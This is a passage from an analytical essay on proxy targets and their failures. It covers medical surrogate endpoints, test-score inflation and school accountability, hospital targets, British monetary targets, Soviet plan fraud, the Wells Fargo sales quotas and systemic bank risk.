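Lowering blood pressure below the usual target also saved lives in SPRINT, an American trial published in 2015. It compared two targets for systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings), below 120 and below 140, in 9,361 people at raised cardiovascular risk but without diabetes. Systolic pressure averaged about 121 in the intensive group and 136 in the standard group. After a little over three years, 155 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 210 in the standard group. Intensive treatment also caused more fainting and kidney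 injury, but the difference in deaths shows that the benefits outweighed these harms over that period.

ACCORD had tested the same two blood-pressure targets in 4,733 of its patients. The lower target reduced strokes but did not significantly reduce the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Even when a marker causes disease, therefore, doctors may be unsure how far to change it in a particular group of patients.

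### Prentice's conditions

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined a valid surrogate as one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. He gave conditions for checking this, which statisticians usually list as four:

- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
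- Once you know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received tells you nothing more about the outcome.

The last condition is P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. It requires the whole effect of the treatment to pass through the surrogate. The figures below are invented and are for groups of 1,000 patients.

| | No drug | Drug that acts only through the marker | Drug that also does other harm |
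|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good marker | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| Deaths among patients with a good marker | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Deaths among patients with a bad marker | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Total deaths | 90 | 60 | 100 |

Both drugs improve the marker equally, and in every group patients with a good marker are less likely to die. One drug prevents 30 deaths and the other causes 10, but a trial that recorded only the marker could not detect this difference.

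Checking the last condition requires a trial large and long enough to count deaths, the kind of trial the surrogate was supposed to avoid. Even if that trial finds no remaining effect, there may still be one. Patients with the same marker value may also differ in other ways. For example, the 200 who have a good marker without the drug may be naturally healthier than the 800 who need the drug to get there. A surrogate valid for one drug may also fail for the next. Lower LDL came with fewer heart attacks in trials of statins, but with more in the trial of torcetrapib.

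Researchers often pool many trials to check whether treatments with a larger effect on the marker also have a larger effect on the outcome. This relationship is strong for LDL cholesterol and weak for HDL cholesterol. Even a strong relationship cannot rule out an unexpected side effect of a new drug.

### Approving drugs on a surrogate

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts lower blood pressure, LDL cholesterol or HbA1c as grounds for ordinary approval. Since 1992 it has also granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions, based on surrogate markers that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then usually run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

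In a 2024 *JAMA* paper, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, later trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had given 29 of the 46 regular approval, in some cases because the drug delayed tumour growth, which is itself a surrogate. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were awaiting a decision. Some of the 26 uses without a demonstrated benefit may also help patients, since some trials were unfinished and others may have been too small or too short to detect a benefit.

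A law passed in December 2022 allows the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Draft guidance from January 2025 proposed that "under way" should generally mean the company has begun enrolling patients. Another draft, from August 2025, recommended that randomised cancer trials assess survival as a held-out measure even when approval depends on a different endpoint, to check that the treatment is not shortening lives.

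### Choosing drugs by their molecular targets

Companies use proxies long before they test a drug on patients. In *Reductionism and proxy failure*, a commentary on John and colleagues' paper about proxy failure, Sadri and Paknezhad (2024) argue that researchers who break a problem into components gradually stop observing the problem itself. They argue that researchers instead optimise the components, which increasingly diverge from what they wanted to study.

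In phenotypic drug discovery, researchers look for compounds that improve the condition of a cell, an animal or a patient, whether or not they know how the compounds work. In target-based drug discovery, they choose a molecule that they think drives the disease, usually a protein, and look for compounds that act on it. With torcetrapib, blocking the protein CETP was a proxy for improving cholesterol, which was a proxy for preventing heart attacks. The drug blocked CETP and improved cholesterol but did not prevent heart attacks.

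In an earlier review, Sadri attributed only 9.4% of approved small-molecule drugs to target-based methods. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the review covered about 150 years, and for much of that time researchers had no molecular targets to work with. A share of all approved drugs is also a poor measure of how often each approach succeeds. The figure also excludes antibodies, such as those that block PCSK9, a protein that keeps LDL in the blood. Researchers chose PCSK9 as a target after genetic studies linked it to LDL and heart disease, and drugs that block it have reduced heart attacks in large trials.

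## School and hospital records under targets

A government usually imposes a target on every school or hospital at once, rather than assigning it at random as in a drug trial. Researchers therefore have to work out the target's effects from records, mostly in two ways.

Researchers can compare the targeted measure with a held-out measure, one that carries no reward. Suppose average scores rise by 20 points on a state's own exam but by only 5 on a similar exam with no reward attached. The 15-point gap is score inflation, the part of a gain that does not carry over to other tests of the same subject. The pupils have still learned more, so inflation alone is not evidence that the target harmed them.

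Researchers can also use thresholds. If officials punish schools where fewer than half the pupils pass, a school that expects 49% to pass is under more pressure than one that expects 80%. Researchers can compare schools just above and just below the threshold, or successive year groups at one school as officials move it. Hospital records can also show the effect of a threshold. If hospitals must deal with patients within four hours, and the records show far more patients leaving in the ten minutes before the limit than in the ten minutes after it, the target has probably changed either what staff do or what they write down.

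### State exams and the national exam

American states set their own exams and hold schools accountable for the results. The federal government runs a separate exam, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), for a sample of pupils in each state. No school receives a NAEP score, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced an exam whose results could earn a school cash or bring in outside supervisors, and scores rose sharply. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information* (RAND, 1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examines whether pupils had learned more. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state exam and not at all on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). In mathematics, fourth graders gained 0.61 standard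 deviations on the state exam between 1992 and 1996 and 0.17 on NAEP. Mathematics therefore improved somewhat, but the state exam made the improvement look more than three times as large.

In RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Stephen Klein and colleagues found a similar gap in Texas. They also found that the difference in scores between black and white pupils was shrinking on the state exam but was large and growing slightly on NAEP.

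In an earlier study, published in 1991, Koretz and others used a discarded test as the held-out measure. When a school district switched from one commercial test to another, average scores dropped by about half a school year, then recovered within four years. The researchers then gave some pupils the old test, and they scored about half a school year below pupils who had taken it when the district still used it. Teachers had apparently become better at preparing pupils for whichever test was in use.

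In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant". He objects that the 1991 study covers one district and names neither the district nor the tests, and he attributes inflated scores to lax test security instead. Results from one anonymous district cannot establish much about the country, but researchers have since compared state exams with NAEP in nearly every state.

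Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, warned that the choice of pass mark or score scale can distort such comparisons. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the pass mark was at the old average, the pass rate rises from 50% to 54%. If it was two standard deviations above that average, the rate rises from 2.3% to 2.9%. Pass rates on two exams could therefore show very different progress for the same pupils without any inflation.

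*Two Watches*, a May 2026 paper by reardon, Ho and Min, estimates each state's average exam score from the number of pupils at several levels of attainment. It compares 628 pairs of two-year changes on state exams and NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years and any pair in which a state had changed its exam. State scores rose by an average of 0.060 standard deviations every two years, and NAEP scores by 0.014.

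The gap of about 0.05 is smaller than the 0.08 that two earlier studies found, one covering 26 states from 2003 to 2005 and the other four states in the 1990s. There was no gap from 2011 to 2013, and between 2019 and 2022 scores fell further on the state exams than on NAEP. If teachers were steadily getting better at coaching, the gap should have appeared in every period.

reardon and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to inflation. State exams follow each state's curriculum, so pupils may have learned things that NAEP doesn't test. Coaching, cheating and excluding weak pupils could produce the same gap.

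State exams are still somewhat useful for estimating changes in pupils' achievement. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, so its estimate of a state's two-year change is typically off by 0.044 standard deviations. A forecast based only on the state's own exam, corrected for its usual gap from NAEP and adjusted towards the national average, is typically off by 0.032. Most of the improvement comes from the adjustment towards the average. On the same figures, assuming that every state changed by the average amount would give an error of about 0.036.

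### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators who altered pupils' answer sheets. They searched Chicago public school records for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for improbable answer patterns, such as the same string of answers on many pupils' sheets. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

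In 2002 the school district retested more than a hundred classes under close supervision, which gave an unusual chance to check the method for detecting cheating. The retest was a held-out measure that teachers could not tamper with. Scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a year's progress on average, while classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept those gains.

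Small changes in incentives strongly affected cheating. Cheating in Chicago became more common after 1996, when the city began to hold back pupils with low scores and put weak schools on probation. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* mentions larger incentives in California, where teachers could receive merit pay increases of up to $25,000.

An altered answer sheet is clear proof of score inflation because it raises a child's score without teaching the child anything. But if 5% of classes each added a year's progress to their scores by cheating, the city's average would rise by only a twentieth of a year, so cheating on this scale cannot explain most of a large citywide gain. The harm to pupils is less certain. A child with a falsified score might miss the summer school that a low score would have led to, but Jacob and Levitt, who measured the cheating, did not measure its later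 effects on pupils.

### Pupils near the pass mark

A target can also change which pupils get help, even when nobody breaks a rule. Suppose a school's rating depends on how many pupils score at least 60. In a class of 30, helping five pupils improve from 57 to 61 adds 20 marks in total and raises the pass rate by 17 percentage points, while helping five others improve from 20 to 40 adds 100 marks but does not change the pass rate.

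Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, tested whether schools responded to this incentive. They studied two reforms in Chicago, the district's own in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which the city began to apply in 2002. The federal law required states to test pupils every year and to judge schools by the share who reached a set standard. Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils who sat the exams under the new rules with pupils who sat them before the rules changed and had similar scores two years before the exams.

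Both reforms raised reading and mathematics scores among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest pupils. The standard differed between the programmes, and when it changed, teachers appeared to shift their attention towards whichever pupils were then close to it. This makes it harder to argue that pupils in the middle simply respond best to extra teaching.

Neal and Schanzenbach showed that scores rose for pupils in the middle but not for the weakest, which is a serious fault in a law called No Child Left Behind. The weakest pupils' scores did not fall, however, so the study does not show that the law left them worse off than before. The evidence also comes from the scores that schools were under pressure to raise, so some of the gain in the middle may have been score inflation.

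### Gains on an exam with no stakes

*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) used NAEP scores to test whether the federal law had improved learning. The law changed less in states that already held schools accountable for test scores, so Dee and Jacob used those states as the comparison group. They then measured how far the other states departed from their earlier trends once the law took effect.

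By 2007, the law had raised fourth graders' average mathematics scores by an estimated 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 59th. Disadvantaged pupils gained the most. Eighth graders' mathematics scores also improved somewhat, particularly among low scorers, but reading scores did not improve.

Coaching for state exams is unlikely to explain the mathematics gain, because it appeared on an exam that teachers had no reason to prepare for. The gain is compatible with the Kentucky and Texas findings, since state exam scores can overstate a gain that is partly real. But the estimate depends on the assumption that both groups of states would otherwise have kept to their earlier trends. Schools also spent more time on reading and mathematics, so part of the gain may have been offset by losses in other subjects.

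### Two thresholds in Texas

Even a fair test of learning is a proxy for how pupils fare as adults. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), Deming, Cohodes and colleagues linked the school records of 887,713 Texas pupils to their college attendance and earnings at about 25. The pupils started ninth grade between 1995 and 1999, when the state rated each high school by its pass rates on a tenth-grade exam.

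Texas's own figures show that the pass rate in eighth-grade mathematics rose from 58% to 91% in six years, which people called the "Texas miracle". The exam had also become easier between 1995 and 1998, according to one analysis of its content.

A school's rating depended on its lowest pass rate in any subject, either among all its pupils or within any large enough ethnic or low-income group. To avoid the bottom rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of at least 25% in 1995, and this requirement rose five percentage points a year to 50% in 2000. A higher rating, "Recognized", required 70% at first and 80% from 1998. Deming and colleagues used pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores to predict how close each school would be to each threshold. They then compared year groups in the same school that were close to a threshold with those that were far from it.

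Nearly all the clear effects were on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam. The table shows how pressure at each line affected them.

| Outcome | Pressure to avoid the bottom rating | Pressure to reach the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tenth-grade mathematics exam on time | +4.7 percentage points | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Newly placed in special education | −0.3 percentage points | +2.4 percentage points |
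| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 percentage points | −1.8 percentage points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 percentage points | −0.7 percentage points |
| Annual earnings at about 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

These pupils earned $14,000 a year on average, so the gain at one line was about 2% and the loss at the other was about 5%. Neither effect on earnings was statistically significant when averaged over all pupils.

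Schools probably took the easiest route to a better rating. Pupils in special education could sit the exam, but their scores did not count. Suppose 90 of the 114 pupils in a year group would pass, or 79%. If the school moves two of the 24 who would fail into special education, its pass rate rises above 80%. If 95 of 212 pupils would pass, or 45%, the school would have to move 22 of those who would fail to reach 50%.

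The year groups in the example are the average size for schools near each line. Schools near the lower line had many struggling pupils, so they had to improve their teaching overall. Their pupils took more mathematics courses, including some beyond the level of the exam. In schools near the higher line, the rate at which low-scoring pupils entered special education more than doubled, and these pupils took fewer mathematics courses. More of them may have graduated from high school, but with special education diplomas, which did not require passing the exam.

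When Deming and colleagues adjusted for special education, the losses disappeared. This is only suggestive, because schools did not choose at random which students to reclassify. The losses themselves are better established. A second method of predicting the pressure on schools gave similar results, with a gain of $194 at the lower line and a loss of $707 at the higher one. There was almost no effect where a weak group was too small to count towards the rating.

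This is the strongest evidence among the school studies that a target made some pupils worse off. Those pupils did worse than similar pupils at the same schools in years when the higher rating was not at stake. But every school in the study had a rating, so the results are not evidence for abolishing ratings, just as ACCORD's results were not evidence for leaving diabetes untreated.

### Four hours in an English emergency department

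In 2000 the British government promised that by the end of 2004 no patient in England would spend more than four hours in a hospital emergency department. It later relaxed the requirement to 98% of patients. It also published a rating for each hospital, and managers of poorly rated hospitals risked losing their jobs.

In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described both improvement and gaming under a four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments. The share of patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. But some hospitals drafted in extra staff or cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured the waits. Some left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit, since the clock started only when a patient came in.

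Bevan and Hood also had a held-out measure, a national survey of patients. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of the patients surveyed said they had. Faulty memories of long, unpleasant waits may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Bevan and Hood wanted more independent auditing of the figures.

None of this shows that patients received worse care. In a 2009 study of English hospitals, Steven Kelman and John Friedman tested whether staff had neglected other work to meet the waiting-time target or had rushed patients out before they were ready. If so, the hospitals that cut their waits the most should have had worse results elsewhere. Kelman and Friedman found large reductions in waiting times but no evidence of the side effects they tested for.

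Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the four-hour limit on waits in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018). Patients' departures cluster just before four hours. To estimate the pattern without the limit, the researchers drew a smooth curve through the waits that were too short or too long for the limit to affect. They used a similar method for treatment and deaths.

Gruber and colleagues estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to hospital, probably in some cases only to end the recorded wait. The researchers compared patients with more and less serious conditions, and hospitals at busier and quieter times. They concluded that the shorter waits had probably saved the lives, and that the extra admissions had mostly added to the cost.

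The result depends on the assumption that waits and deaths would have followed a smooth curve without the target. If the result is right, hospitals gamed the target but patients still benefited from it. Bevan and Hood's figures are a reason to doubt the reported waits, but they do not contradict the estimate of lives saved.

### Report cards for heart surgery

In the early 1990s, New York began publishing death rates after coronary bypass operations, first for each hospital and then for each surgeon. Pennsylvania soon did the same. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but no adjustment can include everything a surgeon sees at the bedside. A surgeon can therefore improve their published rate by turning away patients who look sicker than their records suggest.

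New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Some of the drop could have come from better surgery, some from healthier patients and some from doctors recording more risk factors, which makes the same patients look sicker on paper.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite separated these possibilities in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They followed all elderly heart-attack patients in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, whether or not they had an operation, so surgeons could not change the sample by turning patients away. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states between 1987 and 1994. They measured how ill patients had been by hospital spending in the year before the heart attack, which surgeons could not alter by recording more risk factors.

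After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were roughly 4% to 5% healthier on this measure than before, relative to patients elsewhere. The number of operations rose, mainly among healthier patients. Among sicker patients, heart failure and repeat heart attacks became more common, and care for heart-attack patients as a whole cost more. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

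In a 1998 study, Eric Peterson and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among elderly patients in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. If New York's surgeons had been refusing high-risk patients, more of these patients should have gone to other states for surgery, but the share who did fell slightly.

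Peterson and colleagues mainly counted deaths among people who had surgery, so they could not detect harm to patients whom every surgeon had refused. Dranove and colleagues included those patients, which makes their study the better test of whether report cards helped people with heart disease. But it ended within a few years of the first report cards, so it would miss any later benefit from patients choosing better hospitals or from weak surgeons improving or quitting.

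### The penalty for readmissions

When a patient returns to hospital within 30 days of going home, something may have gone wrong with the first stay. Under a scheme Congress announced in 2010, Medicare has since October 2012 cut payments to hospitals with more readmissions than expected. At first it counted patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Readmissions are an imperfect proxy for the quality of care because a patient who dies at home cannot be readmitted.

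Hospital readmissions fell, but by less than officially reported. Christopher Ody and colleagues (2019) attributed about half of the apparent fall to a change in billing forms that let hospitals list more diagnoses per patient. Patients therefore looked sicker on paper, so Medicare expected more of them to return. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2019) counted every return to hospital, not just readmissions. They found that the total rose slightly between 2012 and 2015, because more patients were treated in the emergency department and sent home, or were kept for observation, and neither counted as a readmission.

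Whether the readmission penalties increased deaths is disputed. In a study of 115,245 heart-failure patients, Ankur Gupta and colleagues (2018) found that readmissions fell from 20.0% to 18.4% after the penalties began, while deaths within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot show that the penalties caused the increase, since deaths might have been rising anyway.

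Wadhera and another group of colleagues (2018) allowed for earlier trends in a much larger study, of about 8 million hospital stays. They divided the years from 2005 to 2015 into four equal periods, two before the announcement, one between the announcement and the first penalties, and one afterwards. Among heart-failure patients, the share who died within 30 days of going home rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the announcement, by 0.49 points after it, and by a further 0.52 points after the penalties began. For pneumonia, the increases were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. Heart-attack patients showed no such acceleration.

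The extra deaths occurred mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, as would be expected if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed. But when Wadhera and colleagues counted all deaths within 45 days of admission, including those in hospital, they found no significant acceleration in deaths for any of the three conditions. Hospitals may have been sending more dying patients home or to hospices, so that more deaths occurred after discharge and fewer in hospital, without any additional deaths overall.

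Rohan Khera and colleagues (2018) likewise found that deaths in hospital had been falling, and that deaths after discharge for heart failure had been rising since before the law, with no clear change when it took effect. Kumar Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017) compared hospitals and found that those that reduced readmissions more tended to have slightly better trends in deaths, although the correlations were only about 0.07 to 0.11. If avoiding readmissions had caused deaths, deaths should have risen most at these hospitals.

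Atul Gupta (2021) compared hospitals that had more reason to fear the penalty with hospitals that had less. He attributed about half of the resulting fall in readmissions to better care, and much of the rest to hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. He also found that deaths among heart-attack patients fell. His comparison probably isolates the penalty's effect better than the other studies do, but those studies raised the most concern about heart failure, not heart attacks. The penalty may have caused a small increase in heart-failure deaths, though nobody has established that it did.

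## Economic records of targets in monetary policy, planning and banking

Evidence about economic targets comes mostly from official statistics, archives and legal findings. Researchers studying Medicare's readmission penalty could compare thousands of hospitals, but a central bank sets policy for a whole country and a scandal usually involves one firm, so there are fewer cases to compare. These sources can still help show whether a target measured the whole goal badly, measured only part of it, or both.

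### Money and spending in Britain

In the 1960s, British data suggested that the amount of money people held (notes, coins and bank deposits) depended fairly predictably on national income and interest rates. If the relationship lasted, the Bank of England could raise interest rates to slow the growth of money, and this slower growth would go with slower spending and lower inflation.

Until 1971 the Bank of England limited how much each bank could lend, and the main banks agreed among themselves what interest to pay on deposits. That September the authorities ended both arrangements and planned to rely more on interest rates. The money supply then grew by about a quarter in each of the next two years, far more than economists' equations had predicted. Goodhart, who worked at the Bank, discussed the failure in the 1975 paper that contains his law. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*,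 quotes his explanation that past relationships depended on the policy of the time, so there was "no guarantee of their exact continuation" under a different one.

The American economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. People's choices depend partly on policy, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. In Steele's example, a government notices that births follow sales of wedding rings, so it restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples would then marry without rings or have children without marrying.

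An invented example shows how this could happen with money. Suppose people hold less money when bonds pay more interest than bank deposits do. In billions of pounds, they hold

M = 60 − 2(*r* − *d*),

where *r* is the percentage interest rate on bonds and *d* the rate on deposits. While the banks keep *d* at 3%, a statistician who looks only at *r* and M will find that M = 66 − 2*r*. Raising *r* from 5% to 8% should therefore cut money from £56 billion to £50 billion. But if banks start competing for deposits and always pay two points less than bonds, the gap stays at two points and people keep £56 billion in money whatever the Bank does. Their preferences haven't changed. The statistician's equation fails because it left out the banks' behaviour, which was constant in the old data.

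Steele considers Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique, because Lucas offered a solution. Economists can model how people will respond to a new policy instead of projecting old correlations. In the example, they would use the full equation and work out how competing banks would set *d*. The accuracy of the forecast would then be limited by how well they modelled the banks' behaviour.

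### The money targets of the 1980s

Britain's money growth in 1972 and 1973 was followed by a peak in inflation, which averaged 24% in 1975. Oil prices had also risen, but supporters of monetary targets took the sequence as evidence that money drives inflation. The government began announcing targets in 1976. In March 1980 it set out a four-year plan to reduce the growth of sterling M3, a broad measure of money, from 7–11% in the first year to 4–8% in the last.

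Sterling M3 grew by about 19% in the first year and overshot its target again in the second. The government nevertheless reached its goal for inflation, which fell from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983, though unemployment passed three million. High interest rates helped to bring inflation down, but they also made bank deposits more attractive to savers, which could increase sterling M3, the proxy the government was trying to restrain. The government raised later target ranges and stopped setting one for sterling M3 in 1987.

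From 1975 Canada's central bank targeted a narrow measure of money. It generally met the targets, but inflation was above 10% in 1981. Banks had introduced new accounts that led people to keep less of their money in the forms the measure counted. The central bank dropped the target in 1982.

### Deregulation or targeting?

In Britain, the relationship broke down after 1971, and the first published target came in 1976. These dates fit poorly with a popular account in which the target itself changed how bankers behaved. Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, for example, describes bankers putting in extra effort or reinterpreting their work to please their superiors.

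The rival explanation is that deregulation broke the link between money and prices. The government abolished controls on moving money abroad in 1979, and in the early 1980s banks began competing with building societies for mortgages. If savers move £10 billion from building societies to banks, sterling M3 rises by £10 billion even if spending doesn't change. West Germany's record also supports this explanation. It had freed bank interest rates in 1967, before its central bank began setting annual money targets in the mid-1970s, and the link held up better there. But the German central bank missed its targets about half the time and often tolerated the misses, so it was not trying very hard to control the money supply.

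One British control directly distorted sterling M3, a measure of the money supply. For much of the period from December 1973 to June 1980, the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, a scheme that bankers called the corset. Banks responded by guaranteeing companies' short-term debts, which the companies could then sell to other investors. This gave companies much the same funding as a bank loan but kept the borrowing out of the money figures. When the corset ended, the borrowing returned to the banks and sterling M3 rose by about 5% in one month.

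Deregulation probably explains most of the breakdown, though the corset shows that pressure on the measure could also distort it. The two explanations overlap because the 1971 reform also changed how the authorities meant to control money. Either way, the problem was that the quantity of money had become a poor guide to the whole economy, for which officials were already responsible.

### Soviet output plans

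In the best-known story about Soviet planning, a nail factory made tiny nails when planners set its quota by number and enormous ones when they set it by weight. In the 1950s, the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed a cartoon showing a factory's entire output as one gigantic nail hanging from a crane. *Newsweek* reported a milder version as fact in 1957, about a factory on the Volga that switched from small nails to large ones. The cartoon satirised a real problem but is not evidence that any such factory existed.

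Better-sourced examples of excess weight come from the economic historian Alec Nove, who wrote that Soviet mills made sheet steel too heavy because their plans were in tons. He also cited the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's 1959 complaint about needlessly heavy chandeliers. However, Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, explains that plans for industry were usually in roubles at fixed prices, while plans for buying food and timber from producers were in weight or volume. Rouble plans also distorted production. Khrushchev complained about oversized sofas, which were the easiest way for furniture makers to reach a target in roubles.

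Harrison studied court and Communist Party records that had been closed to researchers in the Soviet era. Most of the managers in his cases had lied about their output or passed off unfinished and inferior goods as finished goods of proper quality. They had a strong incentive to do so, because missing a month's plan by one percentage point typically cost a factory director a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary.

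Harrison's evidence comes from summaries of 59 trials in 1946 and 1947, and from 88 cases between 1943 and 1962 that party investigators considered proven. Where he could calculate the size of the fraud, it averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. Earlier researchers, relying largely on interviews with emigrants, had concluded that large frauds were rare. It is still unclear from Harrison's cases how common large frauds were, because officials probably selected the more serious ones.

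The false reports did very different amounts of damage. A tank factory in Chelyabinsk falsely claimed to have met its monthly plans for August and September 1943, but it completed each about two weeks late, on 15 September and 15 October. In the same city in 1960, officials accepted 36 apartment blocks as complete although they lacked floors, plastering, water, drainage or heating, and some had no roof. Repairing the homes officially added in 1959 cost 11 million roubles.

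Some local officials met their plans at the expense of other places. In 1958 a district north of Moscow was about to miss its plan for dairy products, so its leaders sent farm representatives to buy 1.5 tons from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold these goods to the state as their own produce, losing money on every sale. The district met its target by taking food from the towns, without increasing the country's supply of dairy products.

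Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which would have required deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader of Riazan province, made extravagant promises. To meet them, farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses, and officials counted some meat twice and some before it was delivered. One province could buy meat from its neighbours, but others had made similar promises and could not all do the same. By October 1960, Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and debts of 350 million. The scandal became public the following January, and Larionov shot himself.

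Soviet planning therefore had both faults. Reported output poorly measured what people could use, and each district had reason to raise its own deliveries even when this harmed another district. Honest reporting would have exposed the unfinished apartments, but it would not have stopped a province from slaughtering the animals it needed for the following year, which produced real meat and ruined the farms. Of these examples, Riazan is the closest to over-optimisation in the full sense, though Harrison's paper is about fraud and does not compare the province with one under less pressure.

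### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, set sales goals for branch staff and paid them bonuses for selling more products to existing customers. It wanted to sell each customer more products because someone who has a mortgage, a savings account and a credit card with one bank is usually more profitable and less likely to leave.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016) describes how thousands of the bank's employees then opened accounts, applied for credit cards or ordered debit cards without customers' consent. To avoid rewarding empty accounts, the bank required new ones to receive money soon after opening, so employees moved money in from customers' other accounts for long enough to earn the credit. Some enrolled customers in online banking with email addresses that were not the customers' own. The bank dismissed roughly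 5,300 people for such practices between 2011 and 2016.

The bank's own analysis of the period from May 2011 to July 2015 counted 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that "may not have been authorized". The common claim that staff opened two million fake accounts comes from these counts, but it goes further than the order does. The CFPB itself found "hundreds of thousands" of unauthorised deposit accounts and "tens of thousands" of unauthorised card applications, which the bank neither admitted nor denied. Dodd Frank Update, a trade publication, gives a later total of more than 3 million accounts, after the bank had extended its review to more years.

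According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2016), Wells Fargo agreed to pay $100 million to the Bureau, $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and $50 million to the City and County of Los Angeles. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, a limit that lasted until 2025. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020) announced a much larger settlement, covering conduct from 2002 to 2016. Courthouse News reports that, in the statement of facts attached to that settlement, the bank acknowledged that the practices had occurred and that executives had known of them as early as 2002.

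The suspect accounts brought in little money. Only about 85,000 of the 1.5 million deposit accounts had incurred fees, totalling some $2 million, and the card accounts had incurred another $403,145. The number of accounts had become a poor guide to how much business the bank was doing with its customers.

It is harder to judge whether the quotas left the bank worse off overall, because they probably also produced genuine sales and nobody knows how much the bank would have earned without them. Customers lost more than fees, since an unwanted credit application can damage someone's credit record.

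The main fault was in what the bank measured. If it had counted only products that customers had confirmed they wanted and were still using a year later, staff would have earned nothing from fake accounts. Scope may have made the problem worse, because the branches collected the bonuses while the whole company paid the penalties.

### Safe banks and fragile systems

Bank regulators traditionally tried to make each bank unlikely to fail. Lending to different kinds of borrower makes a bank safer, because losses on one kind are less likely to ruin it. But if every bank spreads its loans in the same way, the same losses can ruin them all.

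Suppose there are two banks and two kinds of loan, property and shipping. In any year each kind has an 8% chance of losing 20% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 40%, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 15% of the value of its loans. The table compares one property bank and one shipping bank with two banks that each hold half the property loans and half the shipping loans. One failure costs the economy £1 billion.

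| | Two specialised banks | Two identical mixed banks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that exactly one fails | 18% | 0% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 4.6% |
| Average yearly cost if a double failure costs £2 billion | £200 million | £92 million |
| Average yearly cost if a double failure costs £10 billion | £280 million | £460 million |

Mixing the loans more than halves each bank's chance of failure, because a 20% loss on one kind of loan now costs a bank only 10% of its total lending. But any loss large enough to ruin one mixed bank also ruins the other. If a double failure costs more than five times as much as a single one, the economy is better off with specialised banks, even though each is more likely to fail.

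Nicholas Beale and co-authors analysed this conflict, which they called the regulator's dilemma, in a 2011 paper using a model with more banks and more kinds of asset. If the cost to the economy rises faster than the number of bank failures, a regulator may need to make banks differ from one another, even if that makes each bank less safe. A real economy probably does suffer disproportionately when many banks fail, because the surviving banks cannot easily take over the failed banks' lending.

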